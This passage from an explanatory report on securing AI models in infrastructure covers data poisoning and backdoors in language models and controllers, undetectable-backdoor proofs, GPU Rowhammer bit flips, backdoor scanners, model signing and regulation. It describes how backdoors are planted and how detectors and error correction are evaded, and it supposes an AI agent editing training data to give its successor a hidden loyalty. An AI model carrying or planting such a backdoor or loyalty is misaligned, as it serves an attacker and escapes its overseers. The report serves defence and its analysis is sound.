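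Larger models are trained on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but they also need fewer examples to learn from, and the two effects seem to roughly cancel out. If this holds for still larger models, an attacker will need no more poisoned documents than before and will have more places to plant them. Filtering still helps. If a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker would have to plant about 25,000 for 250 to get through.

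The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. Souly and colleagues found a similar result in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a general model into an assistant. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

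These behaviours are all simple. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training, and a model needs no skill to produce it. Teaching a model to recommend a dangerous switching action only during a storm, in convincing engineering language, might take far more examples. The experiments also leave out the safety training that companies give a model after it has learned from the web. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues therefore do not claim to have demonstrated a complete attack.

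The figure of 250 applies to language models that learn from public text, which anyone can add to. A pump controller learns from its plant's own records, so an attacker has to get into the data archive or corrupt a sensor for long enough to affect the training data. But a plant's archive is much smaller than the web, and the supplier may trust it more and check it less.

### A backdoor in a simulated traffic controller

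Some controllers learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. In *Stop-and-Go* (2021), Wang, Sarkar and colleagues planted backdoors in such a controller. The controller drove one car in a line of traffic on a simulated circuit and had learned to smooth out the waves of braking that cause jams. The attacker needed control of the training to plant the backdoors.

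The trigger was a particular combination of speeds and positions among nearby cars. In one version, the car then sped up and slowed down to create a jam, and in another it accelerated into the car ahead. Without the trigger, the controller's total reward fell by at most 1%, which an ordinary performance test could easily miss.

The trigger matters more for infrastructure than the jam does. An attacker with no access to the car's computer could set off the backdoor by driving in a certain way. They could similarly create a pattern of pressures in a water main by opening and closing a hydrant, or a pattern of demand on a grid by switching large loads. Encrypting the sensor signals would not prevent this, because the readings would be accurate.

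The attack might be less reliable on a road than in the simulation. Real sensors are noisy, drivers would rarely produce the exact combination that triggers the backdoor, and a separate emergency brake might prevent the crash. Noise could also trigger the backdoor by accident and expose it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a buyer can't always be sure that a model from an untrusted supplier contains no backdoor. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

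Their definition compares honest training with a secret procedure that produces a model and a key. Whoever holds the key can take any input and alter it slightly so that the model gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

P(the test flags a backdoored model) − P(the test flags an honest model) ≈ 0

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. An efficient test that flagged 90% of backdoored models would also flag about 90% of models without backdoors, so its alarms would be useless.

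Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results. One shows that, if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from an auditor who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the last digits of the input are a valid signature on the rest, and changes the answer if they are. For a pump controller, the signature could be in the sixth and seventh decimal places of many pressure readings, where nobody would look.

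If only one in 2¹²⁸ possible endings is valid, an auditor who tried a billion random inputs every second for a century would have about one chance in 100 billion billion of finding a valid one. Even an auditor who had seen several triggered inputs could not make a new one. But the component is part of the model, and the theorem does not show that it would stay hidden from someone who examined the model's internals.

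The other result covers an auditor with full access, which *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) defines as access to every weight and all the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its starting random numbers. The proof works for random Fourier features, a method that draws many random waves and then learns how to combine them. The attacker draws waves that look random but share a hidden pattern.

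Detecting that pattern would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem at least as hard as some well-studied problems about lattices (regular grids of points). Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar proof for neural networks with a single hidden layer, based on a different assumption. Nobody has proved either assumption.

### What the theorem leaves open

The strong result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. It does not cover the deep networks behind modern language models, where training changes the weights in every layer and a hidden signal has to survive as it passes from one layer to the next. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 work left open the general case with full access.

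One group later constructed undetectable backdoors in ordinary neural networks and language models using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals no more than running it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) says such constructions "remain far from practical". The same paper presents its own backdoors, which it says no test could detect however much computing power the auditor had. Another group built language-model backdoors that no efficient search can trigger without the key, even with full access to the weights, though an auditor might still detect that a backdoor is there.

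A buyer might also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one method, adding random noise to every input. A utility could do something similar by rounding pressure readings to the nearest 0.01 bar, which would erase a signature in the sixth decimal place. An attacker who knew about the rounding could put the signature in more significant digits, though these larger changes would be easier to notice. Brief retraining is less promising because the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

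*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses a different method, related to a technique for calculating the answer to one question from the answers to other, randomly chosen ones. This way, the model never has to answer the attacker's exact input. The strongest version removes every backdoor, but only if the correct answers follow a particular kind of mathematical pattern, and a water network may not meet that condition.

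The utility can also try to verify the training. If it supplies the random numbers and the supplier proves that it used them, the second kind of backdoor becomes impossible. Producing such a proof takes the supplier much more computing than the training itself. These proofs are also better suited to a supplier that only rents out computers than to one whose expertise is in choosing the model and the data.

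### Why poisoned data hides a backdoor less well

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender with enough labelled examples can learn to recognise the triggers of any working backdoor planted through training labels alone. The attacker in this setting controls only whether each training example is labelled with the normal answer or the harmful one. The attack works only if the training procedure learns the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the model was trained on can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the attack fails.

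Kaneko tested whether an attacker could install a rule with a secret trigger in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and whether a defender could recover the rule. Both succeeded when the trigger depended on one secret position in the input. When Kaneko made the secret much more complex, neither did better than chance.

This is consistent with the 2022 theorems, because the attackers in those theorems edit the model or tamper with its random numbers. It does not help a utility that has no idea what the trigger looks like, because Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of triggered inputs. A utility might get such examples only from its logs after an attack, but engineers could still use them to work out which other inputs to block.

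### Changing one bit in memory

A running model's weights are stored as bits, ones and zeros, in the memory of a computer or graphics card. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads some rows of memory so often that electric charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips bits there, even though the program never writes to those rows. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card and used it to damage models.

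The damage depends on which bit flips. The common 16-bit format has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction F, and the value of a normal positive number is

2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, F is 0 and E is 14, which is 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, so the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. The same flip multiplies any weight smaller than 1, except the very smallest, by 65,536. If a pump controller multiplied a pressure shortfall of 0.4 bar by the altered weight, the result would jump from 0.2 to about 13,107.

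Lin and colleagues tried four different flips on five image classifiers. They made 50 attempts with each, moving the model in memory so that the flip hit a different weight, and reported the worst result. One of the classifiers, ResNet50, normally identified 80.26% of test images correctly.

| Bit that flipped | What a weight of 0.5 would become | ResNet50's lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 | 80.24% |
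| Seventh fraction bit from the bottom | 0.53125 | 80.24% |
| Top exponent bit (two of the four flips) | 32,768 | 0.08% and 0.02% |

Random guessing among 1,000 image categories would score about 0.1%, and the other four models also fell to about that level when the top exponent bit flipped. These results are the worst of 50 attempts, so they exaggerate the effect of a single flip. The exaggeration is small for an attacker who can try again, because the average loss in accuracy exceeded 99% after eight attempts.

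Producing a usable bit flip was harder. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card, the researchers found eight flips after testing four sections of memory for 30 hours each. They found none on an A100 server card or a laptop RTX 3080. No flip hit the critical bit in models that used the more precise 32-bit format, though a longer search might have found one. Error correction was off, and the attacker had to run programs on the same card as the victim, which some cloud services allow by having customers take turns on a card.

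A controller with such a weight would probably push the pump straight to maximum speed. Operators would notice, and a cap in the surrounding code would limit the harm. The weight file on disk would stay intact, so a signature check would pass, as it would have with fast16. Reloading the file would repair the model until the next flip.

### What error-correcting memory prevents

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits with the data so that the hardware can find and repair errors. On the A6000, each group of 16 bytes appears to have one extra byte, which is enough to repair one flipped bit or detect two. All eight flips in 2025 were single-bit errors, so switching ECC on would have stopped the attack. ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in the researchers' tests, so some owners leave it off.

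Two attacks in 2026 went further. *GPUBreach* (2026) flipped bits in the tables that record which program may use which part of a graphics card's memory, then took control of the host computer. An attacker with that control can replace the whole model, the code around it and its limits, so he doesn't need to alter a particular weight. ECC still prevented this attack.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then found a way to cause many more bit flips. On an A6000 with ECC off, they counted about 114,000 per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the first attack. At that density, two or three flips sometimes fall in the same 16-byte group. When ECC is on, it can treat three flips as a single error in a fourth bit, so it changes that bit, which was correct, and reports a successful repair.

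The researchers tested four card models but could switch ECC on only for the A6000, because the others belonged to a cloud provider. In four sections of that card's memory, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one that it silently got wrong. Each detected error crashed the card, about once an hour. They also took control of the host computer while ECC was on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the takeover works on all four cards with ECC on, but the paper supports this only for the A6000.

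The attack caused no bit flips on the tested cards that use high-bandwidth memory, the kind found in the A100 and in large AI servers, or on newer cards with the same type of memory as the A6000. A different pattern of reads might work on them. The cards known to be vulnerable are workstation models, which a utility or small supplier might well use for a modest controller.

NVIDIA advises keeping ECC on but not relying on it alone, and OSG (2026), a network of shared computers for researchers, passed this advice on to its members. Owners should also restrict which parts of the main computer's memory the card can reach, watch for unexplained resets and memory errors, and review who shares each card. The fault is in the hardware, so a software update can't fully fix it. For a utility, the simplest protection is to run the controller on a machine that runs nobody else's programs.

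Comparing a controller's outputs with those of an approved copy on another machine would soon reveal a large change in a weight. A very small change might go unnoticed for longer, but it would also do less harm. The Next Web's claim that nobody would find a weight that ECC had silently corrupted is therefore too pessimistic for a controller.

### Searching a model for a backdoor

The theorems show that no test can find every backdoor, but most backdoors that researchers plant are much cruder than the ones in the proofs. Several methods from 2026 search for these cruder backdoors when the trigger is unknown.

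*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack. Language models memorise some of their training text, so the scanner has the model write freely and looks for phrases that recur. It then ranks these phrases by how strongly they change the model's output and internal activity. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures how fine-tuning has changed a model's weights and compares the pattern with that of clean models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) uses methods that need no access to the weights. The main one feeds each answer back to the model as the next question and checks whether the trigger appears, while a simpler one repeats the same question.

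| Method | What the auditor needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's weights | 36 of 41 poisoned models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Comparing weights | The weights, plus clean models for comparison | All of the poisoned models | 2 of 6 clean models trained with other settings, then 0 of 6 after a correction |
| Feeding answers back | Permission to question the model | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | A few, when the model used related words innocently |
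| Repeating one question | Permission to question the model | A trigger in 0.83% of rounds | None in 1,200 rounds with clean models |

The false-alarm figures come from only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. The correction to the weight comparison worked on the same six models that had exposed the problem, so it still needs testing on new ones. The original comparison failed on two models whose only fault was that their developers had trained them more slowly. A utility that buys from several suppliers will see much larger differences between models.

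Microsoft's result covers backdoors that always produce the same output. When a backdoor made models write insecure code in varying ways, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models. The scanner also depends on the trigger being a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote freely, only one was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

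An attacker can also design a backdoor that needs two triggers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, describes tests on language models in which one phrase had to appear in the system prompt and another in the user's message. An auditor who tried only one of the phrases would see nothing unusual. In a control room, the system-prompt trigger might be the utility's name, so the backdoor would not activate in supplier tests that left the name out.

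Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. A probe is a simple formula that estimates, from the model's internal activity, whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes on deliberately backdoored models scored a case of misbehaviour higher than a normal case more than 99% of the time. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger. But even a low false-alarm rate could be a problem in a control room, where an assistant might answer a million harmless questions for every triggered one. A probe that wrongly stopped 0.1% of the harmless answers would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

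None of these methods suits a small pump model very well. It doesn't write text, so it can't repeat memorised phrases, and clean models for comparison may not exist. But it has far fewer inputs than a language model. Engineers can test a model that takes ten readings much more thoroughly, and they can rule out physically impossible combinations.

### Models with a hidden loyalty

Scanners that look for a trigger would fail against a model with the "secret loyalty" that Banerjee and Aarne describe, because such a model covertly serves its attacker without needing a trigger. A planning assistant loyal to an attacker might recommend postponing maintenance at one substation this year and replacing a good supplier the next. Each recommendation would look reasonable, and the two would have no triggering phrase or sensor reading in common.

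Banerjee and Aarne think models could become capable of this soon. They also count AI agents pursuing their own goals as possible attackers. Such an agent, if it could edit training data, might give its successor a loyalty that no person asked for.

No experiment described here has produced such a model. It would be easier to train a model to favour a certain company in a single kind of decision, but that is close to an ordinary backdoor with a broad trigger. It is hard to instil a loyalty that carries over to situations the attacker never foresaw. If someone managed it, monitoring the model's behaviour would be more useful than searching its weights, because a loyal model has to act on its loyalty at some point. Reliable records of its recommendations over several years might show a pattern that is not visible in any single recommendation.

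### Does tampering work outside the laboratory?

In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues left open whether tampering is feasible in practice, while Banerjee and Aarne point to the text that Pliny the Liberator planted for DeepSeek R1. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote. Pliny could gain a reputation from claiming to have backdoored a famous model, so the claim needs independent confirmation. DeepSeek R1 may also have looked the text up on the web while answering, in which case nobody altered its weights.

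Souly and colleagues showed that a small number of poisoned documents can plant a crude behaviour in a model of moderate size. But nobody in these experiments has taken a harmful behaviour from the public web, through a company's filters and safety training, into a product that people use.

The doubt is less convincing for someone who can already write to the weight file, because changing the file takes no scientific advance. The obstacles are limits on staff access and checks on files before they go into service. Bit flips are an intermediate case, because they work on real hardware but require a vulnerable card and permission to run programs on it.

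A better test for infrastructure would use a real controller on a test plant, with its normal sensors, limits and operators. Researchers could give one team the access a supplier normally has and ask it to plant a backdoor. A second team would then look for the backdoor without knowing whether the model had been altered. This team should also receive clean models from several suppliers, so that the trial measures false alarms as well as correct detections.

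## Signed updates: The Update Framework and model signing

No scan can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors, so a utility also needs to know who approved its model and whether anyone has changed the file since. A digital signature can establish both, but the protection depends on who holds the keys, what they sign and whether the device checks the signature. Some of the RTUs in Poland had a signature check that nobody had switched on, and SolarWinds put a valid signature on a product that already contained a backdoor.

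### Hashes, signatures and the trouble with a single key

A signature starts from a hash, a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. The common SHA-256 method reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, and changing a single model weight produces a completely different hash. The supplier combines the hash with a private key, a secret number, to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. A pump controller with the supplier's public key built in can therefore reject an altered model, even if an intruder controls the network that delivered it.

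The simplest signing system uses one key for everything. A thief who copies the key can sign any file, and every controller will install it. The supplier can't safely announce a replacement key with a signed message, because the thief can sign messages too.

An attacker may not need the key, because an old signature stays valid. Suppose version 11 of the pump software has a flaw that lets outsiders change the pressure limits, and version 12 fixes it. In a rollback attack, someone who controls the network offers version 11 to an updated controller and can then use the flaw. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting version 11 to controllers as the newest version, so they don't install the fix.

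### The four roles of The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a published design for update systems that addresses these problems. Work on it began in late 2009 in response to flaws that Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel had found in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software. TUF's designers assume that someone will eventually steal a key, so they divide signing among four roles and give the least power to the keys that are easiest to steal.

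| Role | What its keys sign | Where the keys belong | What it mainly prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of public keys to trust for every role | Offline | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file that devices may install | Offline | Installation of altered or foreign files |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current targets lists | Offline | Mixtures of old and new files |
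| Timestamp | The hash and version of the current snapshot, with an expiry date | Online, so that a server can sign often | Updates withheld without the device detecting it |

The targets role can delegate part of its authority. A supplier could let its AI team sign the list of model files and its control engineers sign the list of pressure limits. Neither group could then replace the other's files.

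When a pump controller looks for an update, it goes through these steps:

1. It starts with a root file that the supplier installed at the factory and fetches any newer ones in order. Each new root file needs enough signatures from both the old keys and the new ones.
2. It fetches the timestamp file and rejects it if it has expired or has a lower version number than the last one.
3. It fetches the snapshot, compares its hash with the timestamp file, and rejects it if any targets list has disappeared or gone back to a lower version.
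4. It fetches the targets lists and checks their signatures, versions and expiry dates.
5. It downloads the model, stopping at the listed size, and checks the hash. Only then can the rest of the controller's software open the file.

The version numbers stop the rollback attack, since a controller that has seen list 12 will refuse list 11. The supplier can still withdraw a bad model by having the authorised signers sign a list 13 that includes the previous model's file, because TUF compares the versions of the lists, not the models.

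Mixing versions can do damage even when every file is genuine. Suppose a new model takes pressure in kilopascals, but the old code around it supplies it in bar. When the pipe is at 4 bar, or 400 kilopascals, the model receives the number 4 and runs the pump as if the pipe were almost empty. An attacker who could combine the new model with the old code could cause this without a signing key. The snapshot prevents this by fixing which version of the model list belongs with which version of the code list.

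TUF can't force an update through a blocked connection, but if the timestamp is valid for one day, a controller that keeps receiving the same file will detect the problem within a day. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular signatures the most controversial part of TUF, because they address a narrow threat. They also require a server that never stops signing and a reliable clock in every device. They are probably worthwhile for a utility that updates its models twice a year, because six months without an update would otherwise seem normal. A station that has lost its connection should keep running its current model and report the expired timestamp to an operator.

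### Two signatures out of three

Each role can have several keys and a threshold, the number of keys that must sign. This matters most for the root role, because if a thief obtains enough root keys to meet the threshold, safe recovery is "nearly impossible", according to TUF's specification.

Suppose there are three root keys, any two are enough, and each has a 5% chance of being stolen. If the thefts are independent, the probability that a thief gets at least two is

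3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single key. Requiring all three signatures would reduce it to about 0.01%. But if each key also had a 5% chance of getting lost, the supplier would have a 14% chance of being unable to sign a new root file. With two out of three, that chance is again only 0.7%.

The thefts are unlikely to be independent. The three key holders may work in one office, use the same brand of hardware key and depend on the same administrator. At LiteLLM, one forgotten master key eventually gave an attacker access to three engineers' accounts. If a shared weakness has a 1% chance of exposing all three root keys at once, the total risk rises to about 1.7%, and most of it comes from that weakness. Giving one key to an outside organisation would help more than adding a fourth key in the same office.

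TUF also prohibits using online keys to approve the files that devices install. This works for a supplier whose engineers approve a new model a few times a year, but it is much harder for a controller that retrains every night, because retrieving an offline key that often is impractical. A program has to sign the new weights automatically, and an intruder who takes over that program can sign his own weights. The utility could limit the damage by letting the program's key approve only weights, while people with offline keys approve the code and the pressure limits.

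### Two repositories for vehicles

Cars contain many small computers, and two cars of the same model may need different software. Uptane, which adapts TUF to vehicles, divides signing responsibilities so that one stolen key need not compromise the whole system. It also uses two repositories. The image repository holds all the approved files, signed with offline keys. The director repository records what each vehicle has installed and uses an online key to sign instructions about what to install next.

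The vehicle's main computer accepts a file only if both repositories list it with the same hash. An intruder who took over the director could send a vehicle the wrong approved file, but not a file of his own. Some of the smaller computers have too little memory for all the checks, so they verify only the director's signature and rely on the main computer for the rest.

None of this restrains a manufacturer that runs both repositories, as Yutong or Newag presumably would. For pump controllers, the supplier could run the image repository and the utility could run the director. The supplier would then need an instruction from the utility to change a pump's model, and a utility employee could install only models that the supplier had signed. Collusion between the two would still defeat this arrangement, and the utility would need staff who could run a signing server.

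### Signing a whole model

A model usually consists of several files: the weights, configuration files and, for a language model, the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that covers all of them with one signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published the introduction in June 2025, after *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* announced the software for the format that April.

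The signing program calculates a hash for every file, writes the hashes into a list and signs the list. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing does not change the model. If an intruder changes a file, it no longer matches its hash, and changing the hash to match invalidates the signature.

The protection covers only files on the list. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers often sign just the weights or the packaged program and leave templates and other small files open to later changes. Signing and checking the whole release would prevent the attack the paper describes. For a pump controller, the release should include the code that caps the model's output. The utility chooses its own setpoints and limits, so it has to sign them itself.

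Signers can use an ordinary company key or Sigstore, a service that removes the need to guard a key for years. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the person or program that trained the model proves its identity and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The service then records the signature and certificate in a public log.

If a rogue insider releases a model as if the company had signed it, the log makes the release visible, but someone at the company has to read the log and recognise that the entry shouldn't be there. Sigstore's claim that the log prevents such releases is therefore too strong. When LiteLLM's own release system signed a malicious version in October 2026, a log entry for it could have looked like the entry for any other release.

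Anyone can verify a Sigstore signature long after the certificate has expired. This helps an investigator who wants to know what a controller was running three years ago, but it also means that a model with a known flaw will always pass the check. A utility that adopts model signing therefore still needs TUF or something similar to stop rollbacks.

### Records of how a program or model was made

A signature shows who signed a file but not how it was made. Two systems developed for ordinary software use records of that process. In in-toto, the project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the hashes of the files that went in and came out, so a customer can check that each step began with what the previous step produced. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how trustworthy such records are. At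 its first build level a record exists, at the second a hosted build service signs it, and at the third the service also isolates each build so that developers can't forge the record.

Such a record could have exposed LiteLLM's October release, because it would have listed the wrong source repository. It might not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because even a record nobody had tampered with could have listed the clean source file. Detecting that kind of attack requires building the software a second time and comparing the two builds.

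Developers of ordinary software have made second builds practical. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a widely used form of Linux, come out identical when rebuilt. Training a model again rarely gives identical weights, partly because of how computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the exact answer does not fit, and adding another 1 changes nothing. Adding the two ones first and then the large number gives 16,777,218. A graphics card adds thousands of numbers at once, and the order can depend on which part of the chip finishes first. The resulting tiny differences feed into the next training step and grow. A second training run also costs about as much as the first.

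Liu and Tsai studied quantization, a step after training that ought to be easier to repeat than training itself. Quantization rounds a model's weights to fewer bits so that the model can run on a smaller computer, and someone other than the model's developer often does it. The researchers looked at the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. Of the 198 that contained a usable file, none recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild it exactly, partly because GGUF has no place to record the environment in which the file was made.

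Rebuilding the files is possible, however. In a trial with eight files from four repositories, seven matched bit for bit once the researchers supplied two missing settings. One was the precision used for each part of the model. The other was whether the processor rounds after both a multiplication and the addition that follows, or only after the addition. In the main comparison, making every computer round twice gave identical files on both types of processor, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they tested.

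The quantizing program also used statistics from running the model on sample text, and the researchers could not reproduce these. Substituting their own statistics changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in one model. The publisher therefore has to supply the original statistics and their hash.

Exact matches matter because a saboteur can hide changes among small differences. When Liu and Tsai allowed for harmless variation between computers, a saboteur could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights by small random steps without being detected. Their statistical test did not detect a more targeted change at all. A supplier of pump controllers can avoid this uncertainty by fixing the compiler settings and publishing them, which takes very little effort.

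### Parts lists for AI

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes a version for AI that covers models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. If researchers discover that someone poisoned a public dataset, a utility with such lists can look up which of its controllers were trained on it.

Most public models don't come with this information. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) automatically generated parts lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and 39% named at least one training dataset. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 7.1% of 1.92 million models did so. The most likely explanation for the difference is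 that it included the many models that hardly anyone downloads.

The generator may have missed some information, because it found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although many developers write one in ordinary prose. Even a complete list would be only a claim by the person who filled it in. Sharif points out in a proposal for an internet standard that the two main formats for parts lists provide no cryptographic verification. A saboteur who poisoned a dataset could leave it off the list.

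### Who signs models, and who checks

Some large vendors now sign their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* says the company signs all the Granite 4.0 models it publishes on Hugging Face. Google has worked with the model hub Kaggle on a prototype that automatically signs each model when its author uploads it, according to OpenSSF. Automatic signing is probably the only way to get models signed by the many authors who would never install a signing program, but it would also put a valid signature on anything uploaded from a stolen account.

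These are the companies' statements about their own models, and there seems to be no recent count of signed models across Hugging Face. The older figures cover signed commits, which are individual changes to a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found them in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on Hugging Face's own verification result for each signature. Signing is more common in ordinary software, but most commits are still unsigned. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.87 billion commits and warns that security-conscious developers are overrepresented among the signers.

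Signing a model protects it only if someone checks the signature. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, examined KServe, a widely used system for running models on groups of servers. By default, KServe downloads a model from storage and starts it without checking the file against any reference. Tools for checking signatures exist, but operators have to set them up themselves.

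Speed is a poor reason to skip checking a model file. Kliukovkin found that calculating the hash while the model downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas reading the whole file again afterwards adds up to 53%. He has proposed building a check into KServe's download program, and the project was still reviewing the proposal when he published his results in July 2026.

### What a valid signature leaves unproven

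When Google (2025) promoted model signing, it said the guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If an attacker has poisoned the training text, the company will sign the resulting model in good faith, and the signature will protect the backdoor from alteration. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that there is no efficient way yet to tie a trained model cryptographically to its data. Even a perfect link would only identify the data, and someone would still have to find the poisoned text in it.

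A signature does not show whether the signer is honest. Liu and Tsai describe someone who quantizes a respected developer's model, adds a backdoor and signs the result with his own key. The signature correctly identifies him, but a customer may take it as proof that the model matches the developer's original. Only repeating the quantization would reveal the difference.

The running model may also differ from the file that passed the check. Kliukovkin's proposed check runs once, before the model server starts. Another program with access to the same storage could change the files afterwards, and restarting only the model server would not repeat the check. Read-only storage and repeated file checks help against such changes, but not against bit flips in memory.

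With a hosted model, the customer has no file to check. Sharif proposes that the vendor sign each answer together with the version of the model that produced it, and says no system in commercial use does this. These signatures would give a utility useful evidence after an incident. To rely on them during normal operation, the utility would also need proof that the vendor's computer ran the stated version. Special processors can sign a statement identifying the program they are running, but the utility then has to trust the processor's manufacturer.

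### What the law requires

Four sets of rules bear on updates to infrastructure and vehicles, and three of them are changing between 2026 and 2028.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC standards CIP-010 and CIP-013 | Companies that run the North American high-voltage grid | Verify the source and integrity of software, and plan for this when buying | In force; revised versions due in 2028 |
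| UN Regulation 156 | Manufacturers of road vehicles | Protect updates from tampering and manage them through an audited process | In the EU, all new vehicles since July 2024 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of most connected hardware and software sold in the EU | Distribute updates securely and keep a software parts list | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 |
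| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Make the system resilient to tampering, including poisoned training data | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid standards, and the US energy regulator, FERC, approves them. In *Supply Chain Risk Management Reliability Standards* (2018), FERC approved the first versions that dealt with suppliers. Under CIP-010, a company must verify software before installing anything that changes a system's recorded configuration, but only "when methods are available to do so" (Inside Privacy, *FERC Approves New Cybersecurity Standards for Supply Chain Risk Management*). If the supplier doesn't sign its updates, the company may have no way to verify them and can still comply. CIP-013 reduces this gap by requiring companies to address verification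 in their purchasing plans.

The CIP-010 duty applies only to systems that NERC's criteria rate as high or medium impact. A power plant generally needs 1,500 megawatts to reach the medium level on size alone, so most single wind and solar farms of the kind attacked in Poland would not be covered. NERC has no authority over waterworks. CIP-010 was also written for conventional software and does not mention model weights, so one could argue that a new weight file is only data.

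In March 2026, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 modified standards, apparently including new versions of CIP-010 and CIP-013. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives their effective date as 1 April 2028. But the rule it cites would give 1 July 2028 when counted from the order's own effective date of 26 May 2026, so companies should check the order itself. In September 2025, FERC (2025) had also given NERC 18 months to close gaps in its supply-chain standards, and *2025-06 Project Update* (Johnson, 2026) shows that NERC was revising CIP-010 and CIP-013 again in May 2026.

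UN Regulation 156 covers buses as well as cars. It requires vehicles to be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails. Authorities certify the manufacturer's process for managing updates, but they do not inspect each update for hidden behaviour.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies much more widely, because it covers ordinary industrial controllers. Manufacturers must distribute updates securely and protect programs and settings from unauthorised changes. The main duties do not apply to products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them later. Industrial equipment often runs for decades, so controllers without signature checks will remain in use long after that date.

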